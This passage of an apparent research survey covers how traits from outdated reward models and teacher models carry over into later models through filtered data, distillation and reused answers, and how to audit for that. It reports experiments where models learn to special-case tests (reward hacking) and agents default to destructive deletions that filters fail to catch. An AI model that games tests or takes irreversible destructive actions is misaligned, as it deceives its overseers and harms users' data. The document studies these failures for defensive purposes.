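In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's likeliest tokens, removing the animal names sharply reduced transfer, and almost none remained when a 160-million-parameter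 model taught a 410-million-parameter one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that harmful tendencies can also pass from a teacher that only scores tokens the student has written. Filtering the text does not protect a developer who distils an older model in this way.

### Conditions under which the effect disappears

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the student's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights of a Qwen model. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA is not always required, and the effect may still matter to developers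 who train whole models.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When the prompt was removed for testing, the same student's rate was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tests under only one prompt could therefore miss an inherited tendency that appears under another.

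Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports very little change in two Llama 3 students. Yet the second paper also reports an approximate reconstruction of the teacher's hidden instruction from the same training data. The data carried information about the trait even though these students did not adopt it, so a null result with one student does not show that the data is safe for training another.

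Researchers disagree about where in the numbers that information lies. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as nearly a random network, which encodes a preference in arbitrary patterns that only a similar network can decode. Tang and colleagues, however, replaced all the numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Reordering or rewriting old data may therefore remove the trait for some models and leave much of it for others.

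### Correct answers with unwanted reasoning

Numbers are an extreme case because the task has nothing to do with the trait. Developers more often reuse answers to the kind of question on which the old and new objectives disagree. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested such a case with programming problems that each came with a few tests, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.

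The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a system prompt telling it to pass the tests, even by special-casing them, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem and selected honest ones. A language model judged every answer, and the researchers checked many by hand and caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final dataset contained 146 honest answers with the reasoning that led to them.

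Azarbal and colleagues trained fresh copies of GPT-4o mini on this dataset and tested them on new problems of the same kind. When the training examples kept the original system prompt, the model hacked less than before. When the researchers removed the prompt, the model hacked significantly more than before, even though every answer it had trained on was honest. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks.

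A commenter on the post pointed out that this last comparison makes the result look a little stronger than it is. The model trained on hacks had the hack-encouraging prompt in its examples, so it may have learned to hack mainly when told to. A model trained on hacks without the prompt hacked the most.

In this experiment, the system prompt represents an old objective that rewards passing tests, and the filter represents a new one that rewards honest code. The filter checked only the programs, not the reasoning. Of the reasoning texts that remained after filtering, 50% mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The most likely explanation is that the student imitated this attention to tests and sometimes acted on it.

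Results with other students support that explanation. Training on the same answers without the prompt raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often. In every model, however, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. Unlike most transfer through numbers, this effect did not need a shared starting model, because any model could imitate the unwanted reasoning in the text. Azarbal and colleagues did not train a student on the programs alone, which would have shown whether any of the effect transfers without the reasoning. A developer who filters old answers by their final result, as automatic checks of mathematics and code usually do, can pass on unwanted reasoning in the same way.

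### Safe tasks from a destructive agent

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used a much stricter filter. They trained a teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, to delete files and accounts even when a reversible action was available. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing the contents of a folder. The filter discarded any plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "clean", or named a destructive tool. Over three training runs, the filter kept 64, 245 and 127 plans.

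In 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, the students chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this difference came from the form of the teacher's plans, which were short and went straight to an action, while the original model usually planned several steps. Students of a control teacher, which had learned the same style with reversible actions, chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time.

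In another test, the students could investigate a problem before acting, and the software carried out their choices. Students of the teacher with the destructive trait destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 11.2% for students of the control teacher and 6.4% for the original model. The difference between the two groups of students is the best estimate of the destructive trait's own effect.

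Dang and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, having another language model audit the plans for any hint of disposal. It removed one plan out of 1,200, and the average rate of destructive choices was no lower afterwards. The researchers suspect that the original filter may itself transmit the teacher's bias. That filter removed up to 84% of the plans and left some tasks with none, so the selection of remaining tasks could reflect the bias even if every remaining plan is harmless. In eight of ten conditions, the runs that lost more plans tended to produce more destructive students. But that pattern could be chance, and larger models showed the effect after losing few plans.

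The averages hide large differences between the three students, which chose destruction 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time although only the random seed differed. All three largely obeyed explicit instructions not to delete. The change was in their default choice when the instructions left it open, which is also where a preference from an old objective would be hardest to notice.

### Traits across several generations

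Old data can also pass through several models in turn. Vo and colleagues trained Qwen teachers on 90 examples that favoured owls, then built chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of the original model that learned only from its predecessor's filtered numbers. When asked to choose an animal, the teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6% of the time and the tenth students 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. More than half of the decline came in the first step, and the trait faded slowly after that.

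These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because an unusually large share of the teacher's output passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so very little of its output passed and the trait disappeared. Filtering can therefore prevent transmission when it leaves almost no data to learn from.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied chains without a filter, in which the text openly displayed traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism. When each student started from the original model and learned by supervised fine-tuning, the trait usually held steady or faded. In experiments with free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds.

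In continued training with DPO, by contrast, traits often grew from round to round, in some runs to an extreme. Each round started from the previous round's model and treated that model's answers as better than the original model's. When the researchers restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared. This fits the theory, because each round of continued training also used the previous round's model as its reference.

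Tang and colleagues planted preferences in checkpoints saved at different points of a model's pretraining, then trained the other checkpoints on numbers each one generated. Numbers from some early checkpoints influenced later checkpoints more than they influenced copies of the early checkpoints themselves. Developers who distil from an earlier checkpoint of the same model could therefore pass a trait on to the current model, even if the earlier checkpoint hardly passes it on to its own copies.

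### From planted traits to old objectives

In all these studies, researchers planted the trait on purpose, and it was usually strong. The owl teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, and the deletion teachers aimed to delete in at least 80% of the relevant tasks. An outdated reward model normally leaves weaker preferences, spread over many features of style and content. None of the teachers got its trait from a reward model that researchers later replaced, so applying the results to ordinary training is an inference. The theorem supports this inference in principle, because it holds for any teacher's loss, but it does not show that the effect would be large enough to matter.

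*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to training on stale judgments, because the trait in its experiments belongs to a judge. The policy writes its own answers and learns from the judge's scores by GRPO, yet it can still acquire a trait that isn't apparent in either the answers or the scores. But 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect on the policy was common to all the judges, so at most 4% could come from any one judge's trait. Successive versions of a reward model probably also agree on most things, so the influence specific to an old version could be similarly small.

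In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, the research organisation Forethought raises the further objection that developers select most reused answers because they are correct or useful, not because they express a model's values, and can track and replace the few selected for the values they express. Forethought replies that goals can pass through written reasoning even when developers filter against them. The results of Azarbal and colleagues support this reply when the reasoning stays in the data, but provide less evidence about answers stored without it.

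Using a student from a different model family than the teacher should reduce hidden transfer, but may not prevent it. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students on the Llama teacher's plans, the average rate of destructive choices rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, although one student's rate fell to 3.6%. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which can carry much more meaning than numbers. Developers often build a new version from the same base model as the last, as Meta did for Llama 2, and hidden transfer should be strongest in that case.

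Later training on current rewards might remove whatever traits remain, but none of these experiments tested this by continuing to train the students under a revised reward. A commenter suggested that Azarbal and colleagues try it, using further reinforcement learning that still excluded hacks. Whether it would work probably depends on the trait. A reward that penalises deletion should discourage destructive behaviour, as long as training includes tasks that elicit it. Such training would not correct a preference for a particular animal, because few rewards depend on that preference. The political stances that Bhatia and colleagues tracked mostly survived preference training for a similar reason.

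A more direct experiment would train one policy under version 1 and another only under version 2, keep the outputs from each that version 2 scores highly, and train a fresh copy of the base model on each filtered set. Any difference between the two copies on cases where the versions disagree would be residue from version 1. The researchers could then train both copies under version 2 and measure how quickly the difference shrinks.

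## What developers report from deployed systems

Reports on released models are less controlled than these experiments, because developers usually change many things between versions. But the reports show which old judgments developers keep, discard or recompute. In two cases, they also trace a visible fault to a much earlier judgment.

### From fresh starts to old checkpoints as teachers

For its 2022 assistant, Anthropic added each round's comparisons to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and trained new policies from the start. Wolf and colleagues later found, in much smaller models, that restarting the policy worked far better than continuing from the last one. After Llama 2 got worse at rhyming, Meta brought back selected answers from earlier rounds. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data so far but used only the latest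 batches to train the policy with DPO. Old labels could then affect the policy only indirectly, for example through the answers the reward model selected for SFT.

Some developers now reuse old checkpoints as teachers, which brings back earlier objectives more directly. *GLM-5* (2026) reports on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. After SFT, the model goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then on agentic tasks such as programming and web search, and then on general conversation. Each stage has its own rewards, and training on them one after another can erode skills from earlier stages. The developers therefore add a final stage to recover those skills. The policy writes a response to a prompt from an earlier stage's training set, and the last checkpoint of that stage serves as the teacher. The advantage of each token is

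$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This ratio replaces the reward-based advantage, so the final stage uses no reward model. Suppose the teacher opens its answer to the laptop question with praise 88% of the time, and the policy does so 23% of the time. Praise has an advantage of $\ln(0.88/0.23)$, or 1.34, and a plain opening has an advantage of −1.86. These updates move the policy towards the teacher's 88%, even if the current reward model would score praise low.

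If two teachers scored responses to the same prompt, the best policy would be the normalized geometric mixture of the two, as in training on mixed scores. The GLM-5 developers reduce conflicts between teachers by taking each prompt from the training set of the teacher that scores it. The policy can then follow different teachers on different prompts, although what it learns on one kind of prompt may carry over to others.

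The GLM-5 developers want distillation to restore old skills, but a teacher's probabilities also reflect its style. In the general stage, the developers included responses by expert human writers because training only on model-written responses tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose. The reasoning checkpoint predates that stage, so distilling from it could bring back some of the older style on mathematical prompts along with the mathematical skill.

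Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, distinguishes GLM-5's use of earlier stages of the same model as teachers from similar methods at other companies. The reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4 describe larger or specialist teachers. Even an unrelated teacher could pass on unwanted traits, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments with teachers that scored their students' text.

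Zhang's survey also mentions that the developers of a later model, GLM-5.2, stopped comparing groups of responses and adopted PPO with a value estimator, because very long tasks needed a separate advantage for each token. Old judgments can survive in that estimator, so the developers would have to refit or restart it whenever they revised the objective.

Averaging weights is another way to retain earlier training. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model for choosing among a fixed set of options, built on the Qwen3.8-27B model. Its developers first train a version that reasons before it answers, and this version becomes the teacher for the next stage. They then run five short rounds of further training. After each round, they average the new weights with the weights from which the round began. If training in round $r$ changes the weights by $u_r$, only half of that change remains:

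$$\theta_5=\theta_0+\tfrac12\,(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4+u_5)$$

The averaging is meant to limit forgetting, but it would also slow a correction. Suppose the developers revised the objective before the first round, and training in each round fully reversed whatever remained of an old change in the weights. Averaging would bring back half of what training had reversed each time, leaving half of the old change after the first round, a quarter after the second, and about 3% after the fifth. Behaviour doesn't change in exact proportion to the weights, so a habit could fade faster or more slowly than this.

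### Four reward models and four batches of labels

Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail how a product combines old and new labels. They train Meta's social chat model from a general assistant, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, using SFT, a small amount of DPO, and reinforcement learning. The DPO stage reuses preference labels that another team collected for Llama 3.1. Nie and colleagues include these labels to keep the model competitive on standard benchmarks, while the reinforcement learning focuses on user engagement.

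The main reward model instead learns from comparisons made for this product. Annotators choose the more engaging of two responses, and each new version trains on all the batches of comparisons collected so far. Nie and colleagues tested four successive versions on four batches from late 2024. The table shows how often each version agreed with the annotators, who had read the conversations but not taken part in them.

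| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September version of the reward model did well on the September batch but was not far above chance on the December batch. The December version agreed with the annotators on 74.2% of pairs in both batches. Adding three months of new labels had not made the reward model worse at predicting the old ones. Agreement was lower in conversations that the annotators held themselves, but the pattern was similar. The September version scored 60.8% on the September batch and 51.3% on the December batch, while the December version scored 64.4% and 66.9%, respectively.

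Nie and colleagues attribute this compatibility to their annotation guidelines, which they changed only when the product required it so that labels from different months would not contradict each other. If they are right, the old labels were still largely correct by the current standard, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

The September version's poor result on later batches is harder to interpret. Newer policies wrote many of the later responses, and the product had gained new features, so the reward model may have been scoring material unlike its training data. A change in the annotators' standard could also produce this result. If December's annotators had reversed the earlier standard on a third of pairs, a reward model that was otherwise as accurate as before would agree with them 57.5% of the time.

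The December version did equally well on both batches, which is evidence against a conflict that large. A single reward model can't fit two opposite standards on the same kind of pair unless it can distinguish the batches, for instance by the style of the policies that wrote the responses. Testing a reward model trained only on December's labels would help settle the matter. If it also did well on September's pairs, the standard probably hadn't changed much. None of the versions in the table provides this test, because each had trained on all the earlier batches.

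Because individual labels are noisy, figures like these could also miss a smaller conflict, such as a modest change in standards. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training raised a reward model's agreement with unanimous labels from 66.8% to about 71%, but its agreement with one annotator's label, chosen at random, stayed at 59% to 60%. Testing only against single labels would not have shown the improvement.

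After version 12 used too many emojis, the team changed the annotation guidelines and the data mixture for versions 13 to 15. Emoji use then fell, but the share of responses containing an emoji was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. The developers may have wanted that level, or older comparisons may have kept it high. The team also discards pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, which limits what the model can learn about those features from the labels.

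The team also revised the reward itself. It had trained models to predict how users would react to a response, and had tried using these predictions as a reward. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and friendly goodbyes are common, so rewarding a predicted thumbs-up encouraged flattery. Partly because version 12 failed, the team stopped using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning, but it kept two of them to help rank candidate answers for rejection sampling. The team rebuilds the rejection sampling dataset at every model update, so it can drop a bad signal without keeping the answers selected with it.

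In one case, a reward model favoured English responses to users who wrote in Hindi. The developers collected extra comparisons to counter this bias, along with new SFT and DPO examples based on failures in live conversations. The rate of wrong-language responses fell from 75% to 1.5%. New data can therefore correct a strong unwanted preference, but they changed several datasets at once, so the extra comparisons may not account for all of the improvement.

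### Older prompts and the replies they contain

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the age of the prompts matters. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on depth of engagement and 1.6% higher on breadth.

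This test concerned old prompts. Both policies wrote new responses during training, which the reward model could score afresh. The result therefore shows the value of training on situations that resemble current use, but it is not direct evidence about stale scores or labels.

In this product, each prompt is an unfinished conversation that includes the chat model's previous replies, and training optimises only the next reply. Old prompts therefore contain text written by earlier versions of the model, and the policy tends to imitate the style of the conversation so far. The developers found some phrases so often, such as "OMG" in 4.14% of cases, that they wrote software to reduce them in both the SFT data and the prompts for reinforcement learning. Together with fixes for inconsistent formatting, this lowered repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

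An experiment with emojis suggests that relabeling wouldn't stop this kind of imitation. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the increase to the conversation history, which still contained emojis when given to the policy. The reward model may instead have given higher scores to an excited tone that tends to come with emojis. Removing emojis from the policy's prompts as well would distinguish the two explanations.

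In either case, an earlier model's style can affect a new one even though every new response receives a current score. Developers who audit only their stored scores and preference pairs would miss this effect. It is also easy to miss because the old replies are in the prompt, which people usually think of as what the user wrote.

### A reward for one personality

OpenAI's account of creature words in ChatGPT describes a verbal habit across several versions of a model. The company first saw it clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed several uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include the words in a check of verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

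The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

Part of the explanation was the Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to be playful with language. To see whether training had added to the prompt's effect, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other responses to the same tasks. The reward designed for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses that mentioned these creatures higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This comparison alone doesn't show that the words themselves earned the higher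 scores, because the responses that used them were probably more playful in other ways too.

The reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt as in responses with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from training on one personality to the model's general behaviour. If mentions started out much rarer without the prompt, the same proportional rise would have added far fewer of them there. That would fit with two thirds of all mentions coming from a rarely used personality.

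At that point, OpenAI still wanted a playful personality and the reward for it was part of the current objective, so none of this required an outdated judgment. The company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that mentioned them. Any responses that had scored highly under that reward and remained in a dataset then reflected an objective the company had abandoned.

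These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. A search of its SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Further searches identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same pattern, while most mentions of frogs turned out to be appropriate.

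OpenAI describes a likely feedback loop. The reward gives higher scores to a playful style, and some of the high-scoring responses mention creatures. The policy then mentions creatures more often, and some of its responses become supervised fine-tuning examples, which make the next model more likely to mention them. This is the clearest report of an earlier reward affecting a later model's training data.

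The report doesn't establish how much of the increase in GPT-5.5 came from the reused responses. Reinforcement learning had already spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality without SFT data, and the same could have happened again. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still active while GPT-5.5 trained. If it was, the model could have learned the words from that reward, and the old responses may have contributed little. Otherwise, the leading explanation is the old responses, together with any earlier checkpoint from which training started.

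Separating these causes would take four training runs, with and without the reused responses and with and without the reward. They would be very expensive at the scale of GPT-5.5, but runs on a smaller model could at least show whether either cause is enough by itself.

It would also help to know whether the reused responses kept the Nerdy prompt when they became SFT examples. In Azarbal and colleagues' programming experiment, students cheated more when the researchers removed the prompt that had encouraged the teacher to cheat. Removing the Nerdy prompt could similarly teach a model to be playful with everyone, while keeping it might confine more of the effect to the Nerdy personality.

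For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added a line to the model's standing instructions to discourage mentions of creatures such as goblins. The line makes these words appear less often but doesn't remove the model's tendency to use them. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the line for users who want the mentions back.

This case was unusually easy to trace because the word "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers and a computer can count it. A reward that slightly favoured praise or longer sentences could have spread those habits in the same way without attracting complaints. The filter also relies on specific words, so it removes responses that mention creatures but leaves equally playful ones that don't.

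### A scoring error in a shared dataset

The error in UltraFeedback shows how far an old judgment can spread once other developers build on it, although the cause was a wrong number rather than a change of aim. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each rating. Separately, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score.

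The error was in the overall scores. In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2023, dvsrepo (2023), an employee of Argilla, which makes software for checking and labelling data, reported that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10. GPT-4's written critiques of these responses were highly negative, so it had identified them as bad, and the error arose between its judgment and the number in the dataset. The proposed fix was to divide the affected scores by ten.

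Argilla found the problem by reading examples. According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the staff sorted the preferred responses by score and saw that many at the top were poor. They then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found mismatches. After they confirmed hundreds of cases, a colleague used a sentiment classifier to look for more and found about 1,800 responses with a top score and a negative critique. Argilla's own estimate was about 2,000.

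Both counts are approximate because the classifier made mistakes. It labeled one critique positive with 99% confidence, although the critique began by saying that the response had not followed the instruction. Still, among the roughly 10,000 preferred responses with the highest scores, the correlation between score and sentiment was strong (−0.60), so a higher score tended to go with a more negative critique.

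The two thousand responses affected only about 3% of the prompts, but the usual way of building preference pairs gave them disproportionate influence. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the version of the dataset used to train Zephyr, an open chat model. That version pairs the highest-scored response to each prompt with a random other one, so a response that GPT-4 had scored at 1 but the dataset recorded as 10 would nearly always be the preferred one.

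Argilla says Zephyr and Tulu used UltraFeedback, and confirms that Zephyr's pairs came from the overall scores. The scoring error probably had a modest effect on Zephyr. Deliberately reversing 10% of the labels did limited harm in the earlier experiment, and the error reversed only about a third as many. Ordinary disagreement over labels is also common in UltraFeedback. *When Data is the Algorithm* cites agreement of only 59% to 68% between the dataset's labels and human judges.

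Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the four separate ratings rather than wait for corrected scores. It chose the response with the highest mean rating as the preferred one. It then trained a new model, Notus, from the same SFT checkpoint as Zephyr and with the same recipe, so that only the preference data differed.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversations over several turns (score) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
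| AlpacaEval, single instructions (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |

Notus's results improved only slightly, even though the preferred response was different for about half of the prompts. The error affected about 3% of prompts, so it can explain only a small part of this difference. Most of the difference came from replacing one kind of rating with another. Because the comparison combines both changes, Notus's gains can't be credited to correcting the error.

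Argilla left open whether separate ratings or overall scores would work better after a repair. Cui and colleagues had compared them by training reward models and testing them on four sets of human preferences. The model trained with separate ratings averaged 71.0% accuracy, and the one trained with overall scores averaged 69.9%. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings are more precise and that seeing four responses together made GPT-4 more consistent. If the overall scores in that comparison also contained the error, the error could account for part of the gap.

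The small difference between Zephyr and Notus also suggests that an outdated objective could easily go undetected in benchmark averages, although many of the changed choices were probably close calls.

Correcting a dataset also doesn't fix existing copies or the models already trained on them. Zephyr's released weights were trained on the faulty pairs before anyone reported them. The binarized dataset, which reduces the four responses to one preferred and one rejected, remains in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* used it for training in 2026, and *Helpful or Safe?* describes it as widely used for methods like DPO. Whether a particular copy contains the error depends on which scores its makers used and when they downloaded them.

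Argilla could rebuild the pairs without new GPT-4 judgments because the original dataset kept all four ratings for every response. A developer who decided to value honesty more than helpfulness could also rebuild them, using different weights. The binarized version doesn't allow this because, as *Helpful or Safe?* points out, it collapses the four ratings into a single label for each prompt. When helpfulness conflicts with another aim, that label favours one of them, and everyone who reuses it adopts that choice.

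## Tests for an old objective in a trained model

Argilla's staff found the UltraFeedback error by reading examples, and OpenAI traced the creature words by comparing reward scores for responses with and without them. Most developers won't have such an obvious clue. More systematic tests exist, and which one to use depends on whether the developer still has the stored judgments, the trained model, or both.

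### Checking the stored judgments

The easiest precaution is to tag each new judgment with the version of the reward model or guideline behind it. The tag should also record which policy wrote the response, so that the developer can tell an old score from a current score on an old response. Answers kept for supervised fine-tuning need tags too, since they have no score to check later. Counting the tags shows how much of the data came from each version, but not how much of it is wrong. Old labels can still be right, as all of them were in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

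The developer can estimate how many of the old judgments are wrong by rescoring a random sample of pairs with the current version and counting those whose preferred response changes. If the change rate is 20%, a sample of 500 pairs is enough to estimate it to within about 3.5 points. Meta's table comparing reward model versions across monthly batches is a related check.

Some preferences will change for reasons unrelated to the revision. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that reverse their preference when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In one test, GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the words that most affected the scores until the preference reversed. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one. These were deliberate attacks, so ordinary rewording should cause fewer reversals. Still, a count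 of changed preferences needs a baseline. The developer could train the current version twice with different random seeds and count how often the two copies disagree. If they disagree on 15% of pairs, a change rate of 20% is weak evidence that the objective has changed.

### Measuring the distance between two versions

Counting reversals ignores how far the scores moved. Subtracting one version's scores from the other's doesn't work either, because doubling every score produces a large difference without changing any ranking. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that avoids this problem, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It starts by adjusting each reward function $R$:

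$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are a state, an action and the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The adjustment cancels any shaping reward of the kind that Keddouri and colleagues used, which can't affect which policy is best. For a reward model that gives one score to a whole response, subtracting each prompt's mean score does the same job. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards:

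$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance between two versions of the reward runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret, the reward lost, as measured by one version, when a developer uses the best policy for the other. The limit is proportional to the distance and to a number $K$, which is large when the test data rarely contain the steps that the two best policies take.

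The correlation and distance therefore depend heavily on the choice of test responses. Suppose two versions agree about everything except praise, for which version 1 adds a point and version 2 subtracts one, and the rest of the score varies with a standard deviation of one point. If 2% of the test responses contain praise, the correlation is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. If half of them do, the correlation falls to 0.60 and the distance rises to 0.45.

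Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's guarantee covers only the best policy for each reward, while training often ends somewhere else. Over all pairs of policies, they show, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret. Their own family of distances, standardised reward comparison (STARC), gives both:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\big(s(R_1),s(R_2)\big), \qquad s(R)=\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

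The function $c$ removes differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies. Dividing by $n$, which measures the size of what remains, puts both rewards on one scale, and $m$ is an ordinary distance. Unlike EPIC, STARC requires information about how actions lead to new states. This requirement is easy to meet for text, because the next state is the text so far plus one token.

Neither distance depends on scale, but the result of training on averaged scores does, so a developer should also compare the spread of the scores. A large distance shows only that the old judgments could do harm, and the developer has to test the trained model to find out whether they did.

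### Testing the policy's preferences

The simplest test of a policy uses a disagreement set. If the policy often favours version 1's choice on those pairs, it may have kept part of the old objective.

A regression can estimate how much. In theory, a policy trained on a fixed mixture of scores satisfies $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \bar r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. Taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt removes the constant:

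$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = b_1\,\Delta r_1 + b_2\,\Delta r_2 + \text{error}$$

If a share $w$ of the scores came from version 1, then $b_1 = w/\beta$ and $b_2 = (1-w)/\beta$. The developer can calculate $w$ without knowing $\beta$, because $b_1/(b_1+b_2) = w$.

In this invented example, each of three prompts has two responses, one that opens with praise and one that is plain. Version 1 prefers the response with praise, and version 2 prefers the plain one. The reference model gives praise a probability of 80% on all three prompts. The policy was trained with $\beta=0.5$ on scores, 20% of which came from version 1. A control policy was trained only on scores from version 2. A positive gap means that the version scores praise higher.

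| Prompt | Version 1's gap | Version 2's gap | Policy's change in log-odds | Praise, policy | Praise, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up a laptop | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.40 | 73% | 60% |
| Adapt a recipe | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.48 | 87% | 73% |
| Decline an invitation | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.40 | 50% | 35% |

An auditor who knew only the gaps and the changes in log-odds could recover the mixture from the first two rows:

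$$b_1 - 0.5\,b_2 = -0.40, \qquad 2\,b_1 - 0.2\,b_2 = 0.48$$

The solution is $b_1=0.4$ and $b_2=1.6$, so version 1's share is 0.4 out of 2, or 20%. The third row also fits, since $0.5\times0.4-1.6=-1.4$. Real data would never fit this neatly, because training stops before the optimum, the network generalises across prompts, and small discrepancies add up in the log-probabilities of long responses, which are sums over hundreds of tokens.

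### Why the test needs a control

The policy in the example gives praise an average probability of 70%. The control, which never trained on a judgment from version 1, still averages 56%, because the reference model already tended to give praise and version 2 only partly corrected that tendency. The residue is the 14-point difference, but without a control, an auditor could easily blame version 1 for the full 70%.

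Base models do have such preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traced them to differences in the base models' own log-probabilities. The differences recurred when the researchers trained new reward models on the two bases while controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data. A control for this test therefore has to start from the same base model as the policy.

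The regression misses anything the reference model had already learned from version 1, as does the accuracy measure that Son and colleagues used. To detect this, the auditor has to measure both policies against a checkpoint saved before any training on old judgments, and start the control's training from that checkpoint too.

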